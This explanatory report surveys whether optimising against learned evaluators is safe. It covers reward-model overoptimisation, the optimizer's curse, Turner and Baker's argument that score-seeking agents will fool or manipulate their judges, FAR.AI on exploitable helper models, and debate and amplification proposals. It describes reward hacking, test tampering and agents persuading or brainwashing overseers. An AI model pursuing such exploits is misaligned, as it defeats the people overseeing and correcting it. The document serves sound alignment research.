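# Is it safe to search for policies that a learned evaluator scores highly?

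## What it means to search against a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score the work of another AI system. Developers use the scores to decide which behaviour to reinforce in training, and sometimes to decide which of several answers a user will see. They need such a model because qualities like helpfulness and factual accuracy have no formula, and because people cannot read everything a language model writes. But learned evaluators make errors, and a search for high scores can find those errors instead of good work. Some researchers think that enough search will defeat any evaluator anyone can build, while others expect evaluators to improve fast enough to withstand it. Researchers have also proposed building agents that value outcomes instead of scores, and limiting the search itself.

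*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early case that is still typical. The researchers wanted a language model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a model on summaries that people had written. Next they showed human evaluators pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and gathered more than 64,000 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a second model to score a summary of a given post. Finally, they adjusted the first model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its summaries would score higher. The trained models significantly outperformed the human-written reference summaries.

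The second model is a reward model, trained on people's choices between summaries so that the difference between two scores predicts which summary people will prefer. If summary A scores two points above summary B, the predicted odds that a person prefers A are e² to 1, a probability of about 88 per cent. Only the comparisons people made tie the scores to quality, so the score for a summary unlike any in those comparisons is an extrapolation.

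*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls this recipe "the basic template still used today", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same three steps: collect preferences, train a reward model, and optimise against it without letting the language model drift too far from where it started.

### The terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. In the Reddit case, the policy is the summarising model, which assigns a probability to every possible summary of a post. A *plan* is one particular course of action that an agent considers and may carry out. An *evaluator* is any procedure that scores plans, answers or behaviour. "Grader" and "judge" mean the same thing in much of the literature.

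Learned evaluators include reward models and language-model judges, which are general language models instructed to grade answers, often against a written list of criteria. Judges are cheaper than human annotators, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy is then trained towards one model's approximation of human values, and can learn to exploit that model's blind spots. Unit tests for code and checkers for mathematical answers are also evaluators, though they aren't learned from data. They are narrower and their verdicts are harder to dispute, but a checker that looks only at the final answer will pass a lucky guess.

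*True quality* is whatever the evaluator was meant to measure. Usually nobody can observe it easily, which is why the evaluator exists, so experimenters need a stand-in. Some use problems with checkable answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators to label the training data for a second reward model. They could then optimise a policy against the second model and measure how its score on the first changed. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A gold model is only a substitute for human judgement, and people's preferences are themselves an imperfect guide to what is good for them.

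### Three kinds of search

Search here means any process that generates or adjusts candidates and favours those with high scores. The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. It can be very effective without changing the policy's weights. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning.

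In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because this is repeated many times, the search can go much further than a single round of sampling, and its results stay in the network. This is still selection, even though nobody picks a winner from a list of candidates. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes this point about gradient ascent, the method of climbing towards higher scores in small steps. Where the evaluator's scores are too high, gradient ascent moves towards the overrated results.

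An agent can also search while it runs. A coding agent told to make a program faster might think of several approaches, predict how each would turn out, rate the predictions and carry out the plan with the highest rating. The rating may come from a separate model or from the agent's own beliefs about what its reviewer will like. Unlike in best-of-n, the agent may understand a good deal about the evaluator and can use that understanding when it comes up with plans.

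The amount of search is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a starting policy. For each answer drawn from the new policy, the answer's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For example, if the new policy gives only answers from a set that the starting policy hit one time in a hundred, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

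In training, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times a constant β. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to the power of its score divided by β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other answer is multiplied by about 22,000, even if the extra point was a mistake.

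For best-of-n, many papers used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

as the exact divergence between the policy one samples from and the policy that results from keeping the winner. It gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be badly loose. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many samples one draws, the most that selection can do is to produce the good output every time, and that is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when every single answer is so improbable that the same one hardly ever turns up twice among the n. Long passages of text are often like that; yes-or-no answers are not.

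Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move a policy far. In tasks like summarisation, OpenAI's researchers had used reinforcement learning to reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. OpenAI estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to move that far. For small divergences, however, best-of-n produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does, so the KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it has improved.

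### The optimizer's curse

Search can find an evaluator's errors even if the evaluator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows why in decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because a project is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

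Suppose an evaluator scores ten equally good summaries, each with a true value of 0, and its errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The top score will average about 1.5, according to the figures in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With a hundred summaries it will average 2.5, and with a thousand 3.2. The winner's true value is always 0, so searching through more summaries here only increases the overestimate.

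Real options do differ in quality, and then the picture changes. Let the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, so that quality varies exactly as much as the error does. Half of the winner's score is now real on average:

| Options | Winner's score, all options worth 0 | Its true value | Winner's score, quality varies | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
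| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The overestimate still grows with the number of options, but so does the winner's true quality, so drawing a thousand candidates is better than stopping at ten. The curse alone shows that the winner can be expected to disappoint, not that search makes things worse. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values move steadily apart. When the options are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the chance of picking the best is one in three. When neighbouring options are three standard deviations of error apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option wins 98 per cent of the time.

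Choosing the highest-scoring option is more likely to cause harm when some scores are less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will be around $12 among the good actions and around $96 among the bad ones. Picking the highest estimate overall leads to a loss roughly nine times in ten, even though no estimate is biased.

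Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy from Bayesian statistics, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out at some length. Before looking at any scores, write down a prior, that is, a probability distribution for the true values. Write down too how large the errors are likely to be. Then use Bayes' rule to combine the two with the scores, and rank the options by the resulting averages instead of by the raw scores. If everything is normal and the errors are independent, each score shrinks towards the prior average by the factor

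τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. In the first half of the table τ is zero, so the factor is zero and the scores count for nothing, as they should. In the second half the factor is one half. The correction there makes the forecast honest without altering the choice, since all the scores shrink alike. With the ten actions it does alter the choice. Give all ten a prior average of $0 and a τ of $20, and the alluring $96 shrinks to less than $4, while the modest $12 hardly moves.

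The remedy assumes that the prior and the error estimates are right, and for a sufficiently wide search they have to be right nearly everywhere. If the model of the errors has a gap, so that a few bad options look both excellent and well measured, those options will still score highest after the correction. *Goodhart's Curse* concludes that a search over a very wide space would select for such flaws just as it selected for flaws in the original scores. This is probably a minor worry for a firm comparing six projects, but it is a serious one for a reward model, because training may reach the unfamiliar answers on which nobody has checked the evaluator's accuracy.

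The curse is the statistical core of Goodhart's law, which is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, class the curse as the "regressional" variant, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In the other variants, selection leads to extreme conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, an intervention breaks the causal link between them, or another agent games the measure.

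### Selection, aims and tampering

Discussions of search against a learned evaluator often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that training selects policies that score well. This is nearly true by construction, though training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces at some point. If the Reddit reward model overrates confident prose, training will tend to make the summaries more confident, even if the summarising model has no internal representation of a reward model.

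A further claim is that the trained agent itself aims for high scores, meaning that it chooses actions by predicting what the evaluator will reward. Two policies could write the same overconfident summaries, one out of trained habit and the other because it predicts that the evaluator will reward them. If both are told that a new evaluator prefers caution, the first may well carry on as before while the second changes its style at once. The difference matters because an agent that aims for high scores has a reason to look for weaknesses in the evaluator that training has not yet rewarded it for exploiting.

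Tampering is a separate problem, in which the agent interferes with the machinery that computes or records the score, for instance by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass. Wang and colleagues' classification separates policies that exploit a judge's blind spots from policies that alter tests, logs or tools. Protecting the machinery doesn't stop an answer from fooling an evaluator that is running exactly as its makers built it. The question here is about selection and the agent's aims, and it would remain even if nobody could touch the scoring code.

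## The case that an agent seeking high scores will defeat its evaluator

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that an agent whose main aim is a high score will end up fooling its evaluator, and that nobody should build one. Turner calls such an agent a "grader-optimizer"; this report uses the term "score-seeking agent". Turner restated the case the same year in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, after finding that many readers had missed the point.

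### The argument

Take an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers divide the work between an actor, which proposes plans, and an evaluator, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield and scores it accordingly. They then have to build a good evaluator and train the actor to want plans that score highly. Turner and Baker suppose that the training succeeds completely, and argue that this success is what causes the trouble:

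1. The actor wants high scores. It wants diamonds only in so far as diamonds raise the score.
2. It can choose among a vast number of plans, because every further step multiplies the possibilities.
3. The evaluator scores some of these plans far too highly, and a few of them outscore every plan that really makes diamonds.
4. A sufficiently capable actor will find one of those few.
5. It will prefer that plan, since the plan has the higher score and the actor cares about nothing else.

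An agent with ten possible actions at each of a hundred steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. If the evaluator badly misjudges only one plan in 10⁵⁰, that still leaves 10⁵⁰ misjudged plans. The evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform, which depends on whether the best-scoring bad plan the agent can find scores higher than the best-scoring good one.

The argument depends on the actor being good at finding misjudged plans that outscore the best honest ones. However many misjudged plans there are, most might score below that level, and the actor might never come across the rest. A score-seeking agent has an advantage over best-of-n sampling in this search because it can use what it knows about the evaluator.

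This is also why Turner and Baker reject the usual reassurance that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. That may be true of plans written to make diamonds, but it is much less clear for plans written to impress the judge. If you grade plans by the number of diamonds they promise, and someone as clever as you knows this and wants only a high grade, you shouldn't expect to receive the most honest plan. Turner and Baker see no reason why the judge would do better if both sides became more intelligent together.

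Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar ability, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is "reasonably smarter" than the agent. These are personal judgements, and the second is more contentious. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks a sufficiently competent evaluator could have no errors that the agent can exploit.

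*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* argues that an agent aiming at predicted diamonds can go far wrong, even if predicted diamonds seem a close stand-in for real ones. It compares this agent with two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. If both people became superintelligent, then as far as Turner can tell, both would still produce diamonds, though they would disagree about the colour. But a superintelligent agent that wants high evaluations of its diamond plans probably won't produce any, because it never wanted diamonds.

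### The child who wants a good evaluation

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a story. A boy has been getting into trouble at school, and his mother wants him to work hard and behave well. Suppose she can choose his motives. She could make him care about hard work and good behaviour themselves, or she could make him care above all about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The boy with the second motive is "evaluation-child". He plans his days using a mental model of his mother. He imagines her looking over each plan, adds up the marks she would give it for work and for behaviour, and picks the plan with the highest total.

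At first the boy does his homework, and his mother relaxes. Then he learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and would unknowingly give slightly higher marks to plans that keep him near the gym, so he spends a little less effort on his work and a little more time there. As he gets smarter, he works out in detail how she evaluates plans. He discovers that if he writes a certain string of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the mother he imagines gives him ten million marks instead of the usual eight or nine.

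If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument so persuasive that his imagined mother would give top marks to anything. Worse, he could write and release a program that becomes a second superintelligence, built to persuade her to give this plan the highest mark. If writing the program takes fewer steps than persuading her himself, it leaves more steps free for anything else, so exponentially more of the possible plans include the program. Even if he picked at random among the top-scoring plans, he would then probably pick one that releases it.

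The boy never disobeys, and he has exactly the motive his mother chose. Her mistake was to choose a motive that refers to her own judgement, which can be wrong about what counts as hard work. A boy who cared about hard work itself could also make mistakes, but he would have no reason to look for cases she misjudges.

The story assumes that marks have no upper limit, so a trick can always score higher than honest work. If the maximum mark were ten, a good plan could tie for the highest score. Turner and Baker considered scores with an upper limit and granted that some good plans would probably reach it, but they expected many bad plans to reach it too.

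### Simple goals and exhaustive search

Turner and Baker expect a superintelligent actor to exploit its evaluator even when the goal is much simpler than human values. Their examples are making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe. A short program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the evaluator in their example has to score plans for acting in the world, and a plan can mislead it about whether anyone played a game at all. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the search for high scores and not from the goal, so choosing a simpler goal helps very little. Their argument relies on intuition about extreme cases, and it doesn't show how capable an actor must be to exploit its evaluator.

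They find the same fault in a common idealisation of a rational agent, which considers every possible sequence of actions, predicts the results, scores them with a fixed utility function and carries out the plan with the top score. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any real computer to run. Considering one more plan can lead such an agent to a worse choice, even though it can discard the plan, because it will do so only if its evaluation shows that the plan is worse. A search through all plans is certain to include the ones that the evaluation gets most wrong.

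Turner and Baker try several ways of scoring diamond plans against such a search:

- A group of people could think about each plan for 5,000 years and then write down how many diamonds it would produce. People aren't secure systems, however, and among so many plans there will be one that impairs their thinking and makes them write down a huge number.
- A simple formula could count diamond crystals in a predicted future a hundred years from now. The search may then pick a plan that makes diamonds exist briefly at the right moment, or one about which the predictive model is badly wrong.
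- The agent could use a learned concept of a diamond that resembles ours. The search will then favour whatever object excites that concept most, and this need not be a diamond.

Adding a rule that gives the lowest score to any suspicious plan doesn't help much, because the rule would have to recognise every plan that deserves suspicion. That is about as hard as scoring every plan correctly.

The optimizer's curse is usually mild when choosing between a few options, so these arguments don't rule out doing that. A researcher who happens to be grumpy while thinking about one of three projects may reject the best one, but that mistake is unlikely to be disastrous.

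### The non-adversarial principle

Turner has another objection, which would apply even if the agent never defeated the evaluator. It draws on the "non-adversarial principle", a proposed rule that advanced AI should be designed so that it and people never come into conflict. If designers worry that an AI will disable its off switch, they should first ask how to build an AI that wants the switch to work, and only then think about guarding it. Similarly, nuclear power stations have containment buildings, but their designers don't expect the core to melt down in normal operation. A sensible engineer would also avoid building a machine whose parts work against each other.

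A score-seeking actor paired with a vigilant evaluator looks much like that toaster. The designers put effort into a search for the evaluator's weaknesses, then more effort into defending against it. They must also be confident that the search will find nothing, although a capable actor may try things they never imagined. In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner concedes that an evaluator that ranks a good plan above all others may well exist mathematically, but he doubts that anyone will find it and thinks nobody should try.

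The principle is a reason to prefer a different design if a better one is available. That reason is much weaker if, as Shah argues, the alternatives contain a similar conflict. The principle gives no reason to think that any particular evaluator will fail.

### What the argument covers

Turner and Baker's argument concerns only what a trained agent is motivated by, not the use of scores in training. A developer who watches an agent wander about and rewards it for touching a diamond is using an evaluator, but the resulting agent may want diamonds, shiny objects, or nothing in particular. Turner and Baker do not object to using an evaluator to train an agent to care about diamonds.

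The argument also holds without tampering. Suppose the score is how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. No agent can bribe or threaten Einstein, but he might still overrate some plans, and a score-seeking agent has a reason to find them.

Planning is also compatible with caring about the world. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun has scored some plans, but their goal is a good day out. They would be score-seeking only if their whole goal were to find the plan with the highest fun rating. Turner's contrasting example is a man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to delude himself more effectively.

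The argument applies to several well-known proposals, including the approval-directed agent proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after careful thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Turner accepts that fooling the overseer should be a minor problem if the agent has only a few available actions. But if an action can be, say, three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that mislead the overseer.

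Defenders of approval-directed agents can reply with an argument that *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) takes from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants its utility function to return a high number may edit the function. If it instead judges every plan with its current function, editing the function will usually score badly. Demski suggests applying the same approach to human approval. An agent that wants a person's future approval may brainwash that person, but if it judges plans by what the person would think of them today, brainwashing will get a low rating.

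This deals with plans to change the judge but not with plans that fool the judge in its current form, and evaluation-child was already consulting his present model of his mother. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, which is sympathetic to the idea, describes two further difficulties. A person considers millions of plans a year in ordinary life, so no human could inspect all of an AI's plans, and the agent would need a learned substitute for its overseer. Nobody knows what happens when the substitute's evaluations differ from the overseer's. And if the agent is inventing futuristic technology, even a faithful copy of the overseer won't understand many of the plans it has to judge.

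Turner's argument also applies to some forms of amplification, another of Christiano's ideas, in which a person or model becomes a stronger overseer by consulting many copies of an AI assistant. It applies when an agent wants high ratings from the amplified overseer for their own sake, but not when amplification only helps to train an agent with other aims.

The last group of proposals relies on idealised judges, for example by having an AI choose the plan that a vastly wiser simulated humanity would rate highest. Turner objects to this too, however wise the judges are, but makes an exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic group of designers would recommend, runs it, and shuts itself off. That AI follows a recommendation, so it has no reason to look for plans the designers would overrate.

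### The evaluator that approves one plan

The argument may not hold for every evaluator. One reader suggested an evaluator that gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. Even the most powerful score-seeking agent would then sit down and chew the gum that way. It couldn't fool the evaluator, because the designers have written the answer into it.

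Turner agreed, and narrowed the claim in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* to say that we don't know how to build an agent that searches all real-world plans for the top score and picks one that both does what we wanted and is one we couldn't have specified ourselves. A whitelist is safe because the people who write it already know the plan. Turner expects it to stop being safe once they want the agent to find something new, even something as modest as a way to pick five flowers.

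Another commenter pressed the objection using an idealised judge, the wise simulated humanity. It could first work out which program it would recommend, and then approve only the plan to run that program and shut down, checking the plan by comparing text. The commenter argued that this would be as safe as the arrangement Turner had made an exception for. Turner called this a good point and tentatively answered that the objection seems right if comparing text really is enough. But if the judge has to understand the agent's hidden context to be sure that the harmless-looking text isn't a dangerous program in some other language, the judge can probably be fooled again. Turner thought the second case was more likely.

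After this exchange, the argument is strongest where developers hope to check plans that they couldn't have produced, which is also where a powerful AI would be most useful. Turner made a similar point when someone asked why there couldn't be a general rule for excluding misleading plans. A commenter who accepted part of the case thought that score-seeking would fail worst if people built the evaluator directly instead of letting it develop gradually alongside the range of plans, if the evaluator looked only at a plan's consequences, and if the agent considered large numbers of very unusual plans. An evaluator that looked at more than consequences might mark a plan down because it resembles known forms of manipulation, whatever results it promises. On this view, the danger is a matter of degree, and designers can influence it without giving up evaluators.

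### Vulnerable helper models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that most proposals for aligning a powerful AI rely on other models, such as reward models, to train or check it. It argues that any such scheme takes on the vulnerabilities of these "helper" models. As far as FAR.AI knew in 2023, no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers, with modest results, and even Go programs that play far better than any human lost to opponents trained specifically to exploit them.

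Unlike Turner and Baker's argument, this one doesn't need an agent that wants a high score. The "adversary" may be no more than the algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights. FAR.AI's argument therefore covers ordinary reward modelling, which Turner and Baker leave alone. It also makes a weaker claim, about risk and not about certain failure. FAR.AI rated each type of scheme by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have:

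| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only test or inspect | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

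The ratings are subjective, and no scheme escapes the problem entirely. Imitation does fairly well because training only pushes the model to match its examples, and the nearest thing to gaming the evaluator is to copy them too closely. But its performance tops out at roughly human level. Amplification by imitation tries to get past that limit by letting an imitator question copies of itself. The imitator has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but if a copy does fail, its bad answer can spread to everything that depends on it.

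Tools that only test or inspect a finished system are safer because their results aren't used to train it. In practice the results still have some influence on training, because a laboratory that has spent a fortune on a model will be reluctant to scrap it after one failed check and is more likely to adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any safer.

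FAR.AI put the chance of solving the robustness problem before transformative AI at 20 per cent, after it at 45 per cent, and never at 35 per cent. "Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller errors may remain. In FAR.AI's example of a smaller error, which would annoy a self-driving car's passengers but not kill them, the car's reward model awards 1 point for arriving, takes away 10 for crashing, and mistakenly awards 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs.

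FAR.AI expects helpers to stay vulnerable for some time, so it favours methods that work despite this. Developers could keep the main system from querying any helper that doesn't supply its training signal, and could use several very different kinds of helper in the hope that at least one flags a problem. Adding more evaluators of the same kind is less promising, since an input that fools one model often fools others. Where the helper does supply the training signal, developers could periodically return the policy to an earlier version and retrain it with an evaluator that has since learned from its mistakes. The evaluator would then need to avoid repeated failures on the same exploit, which is easier than resisting every new exploit the first time.

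## The case that the evaluator can be kept ahead of the agent

Rohin Shah agrees with Turner that every evaluator will make mistakes, but he thinks an evaluator can still be good enough that the particular agent it faces can't exploit them, just as a chess grandmaster makes mistakes that a beginner can't see or punish. Shah thinks Turner's examples look hopeless because they pair a brilliant agent with a judge who is easy to fool. Evaluation-child becomes superintelligent while his mother remains an ordinary parent, and the story might go differently if she had kept pace with him.

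Shah would have developers use a strong evaluator to oversee training, without aiming for any particular motives in the agent. He isn't proposing that they try to build a score-seeking agent, but he thinks it would be acceptable if the agent ended up wanting high scores from that evaluator. He adds that developers need an accurate evaluator even if they want to give an agent good values, because without one they may reward the wrong values.

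Christiano has suggested that a reward function doesn't have to capture everything people want. It may be good enough if, when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. An agent can't aim for errors it can't foresee. Selection can still land on such errors by chance, as in the optimizer's curse, so this standard protects better against deliberate exploitation than against a very large amount of blind sampling.

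### What the evaluator can see

Suppose an agent proposes to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An evaluator that sees only this plan has to work out from the sequence what the resulting organism would do, and it may not be able to. But the agent presumably had a reason for choosing the sequence. Shah argues that a good evaluator would also see the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. It might then be able to tell that the agent devised the plan to achieve people's goals in a normal way, and could approve it with some confidence without predicting every consequence.

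The informed oversight problem is to ensure that the evaluator knows whatever the agent knows about how good its proposal is. Christiano gives the example of an agent that earns rewards for original art. A judge who sees only the finished painting may not realise that the agent copied it. The judge can check which pictures the agent looked at while it worked, but there is no such record if the agent's network memorised the pictures during training. Christiano thought that exposing the copying in that case would take new techniques.

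*Informed oversight* considers letting the evaluator see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The evaluator could then use all the agent's information, so its estimate of the action's value should be as good as the agent's own. But the evaluator would have to understand something about how that particular agent thinks, and the article looks for a more general solution that assumes less.

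Access to the agent's reasoning also makes the evaluator easier to defend. Normally the agent can choose which weakness to exploit, so the evaluator has to guard against all of them. If the evaluator can see which weakness the agent is targeting, it can concentrate on that one. Christiano thought the main hope for a secure evaluator was that it could be smarter than the agent and also see some of its reasoning.

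One reader objected that the agent's thoughts might contain no attack to detect. If an innocent line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluator, training will reinforce it, even if the agent never thinks about the evaluator. Another commenter replied that the evaluator could inspect successive versions of the model, find where the problem began, and restart training from just before that point. The evaluator could also reject anything it was unsure about. The commenter expected the worst attacks to come from the model rather than the training process, because the training process is much less intelligent than the model it produces. But the commenter conceded that all of this fails if the evaluator is too easy to fool. The reader's objection applies directly to ordinary reward modelling, where training does most of the searching for high-scoring policies.

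An evaluator that is ahead of the agent today also has to stay ahead. Shah argues that a good evaluator would reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. It would approve plans for making the evaluator wiser, or for working out how to align the agent's successors. This only helps if the evaluator can recognise which plans would make the agent much smarter. It also doesn't cover capabilities the agent gains when its developers train it further, so the developers have to show the same restraint.

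### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an approval-directed agent called Arthur, an AI that takes whichever action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if better ones exist.

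Hugh could play chess himself, but delegating to Arthur saves him work because Arthur predicts most of Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them. This lets Hugh oversee many Arthurs at once. Even when a decision has to be made in a moment, Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The predicted ratings can also apply to small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices a second, each guided by a prediction of what Hugh would say after giving it his full attention, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

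Hugh can also become more capable as Arthur does. Arthur might help him define a better overseer, advise him while he rates, or oversee a more powerful successor. At each stage the overseer only has to be somewhat more capable than the agent. By contrast, someone who gives a superintelligent agent a fixed goal has to get the goal right at the start.

Christiano expects this design to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will act half-heartedly, and people will soon notice unless Hugh approves of hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a motive to conceal the mistake. This is more comforting than the evaluation-child story, but it depends on Arthur having few harmful actions available that a careless Hugh would rate highly. Turner doubts that this is true for any rich set of actions.

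How Hugh rates actions also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Christiano's remedy is to make the ratings reflect what is at stake. If a safe crossing still got a 1, but a detour got 0.9 and driving onto a collapsing bridge got −100, the expected rating for crossing would fall to about −0.01 and Arthur would take the detour.

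A reader worried that a search through every possible course of action would find one whose description brainwashes Hugh, the evaluator, into approving it. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the options. Arthur, the agent, would also choose single actions rather than long sequences, which leaves fewer chances for manipulation. And a description that brainwashes its reader need not describe a plan that does harm when carried out. But the reply included a concession that a long enough search would find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if a stupid process generated them.

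*Approval directed agents* proposes a more ambitious answer, making Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well. Arthur would then perform each step of his reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for ways to fool him, so Arthur wouldn't look. This would remove the motive that Turner's argument depends on, but nobody has shown how to train it into a neural network. A later reply to readers described the idea as not really relevant to advanced AI built with current methods. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

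### Building a stronger judge

Developers need a way to give Hugh the help of many assistants. Christiano's amplification starts with a person and a fairly weak AI assistant. The person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of the assistant, and combines their answers. This is slow, but the group can answer questions that neither the person nor a single assistant could. Developers then train a new assistant to give the group's answers directly, or to produce work that the group rates highly. The person moves on to harder questions with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

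In every round, the overseer is a person with many copies of the latest assistant, while the model in training is only one assistant. This gives the overseer its advantage, which lasts only if hard questions can be divided into manageable parts and errors don't build up from one round to the next.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which is closely related to amplification. Developers first train AI helpers on tasks that people can judge unaided. The helpers then assist people in judging a harder task, and developers use those judgements to train a reward model for it. To train an agent to write novels, for example, developers would want people to judge a great many novels, which would take too long to read. So they might first train one helper to summarise plots, another to track character development, and another to check the prose.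 Each of these jobs is much easier than writing a novel. The method assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it, and that helping with the evaluation is easier still.

Debate helps a judge evaluate an agent by having a second agent argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a setup in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers can train a single model to play both sides, so that the critic is as capable as the agent it criticises.

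Suppose a company wants to know the total of 1,024 invoices, and its auditor has time to check only one. An AI overstates one invoice by £10,000, so it gives the total as £610,000 instead of £600,000. If the auditor picked an invoice at random, they would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the overstated one.

In a debate, a second AI disputes the total, and the first has to state how much each half of the pile contributes. It claims £310,000 for one half and £300,000 for the other. Because the two figures have to add up to the false total of £610,000, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to the £310,000. The first AI now has to split that half. It can move the error around among its subtotals but can't get rid of it. After ten splits a single invoice is left, the auditor finds that it doesn't match the claimed amount, and the opponent wins. If the first AI had told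 the truth, every subtotal would have been right, and the opponent's objections would have led to an invoice that matched.

The auditor has checked ten small sums and one piece of paper. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate in general as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify. Invoices suit this unusually well because each can be checked on its own. But there may be no single fact a judge can look up to settle whether a new economic policy would be wise.

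Irving and colleagues compare debate to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to verify. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins from a given position in a board game is often such a problem. A full proof might have to cover every possible reply to every move, but in a debate each side plays its best moves and the judge follows a single game.

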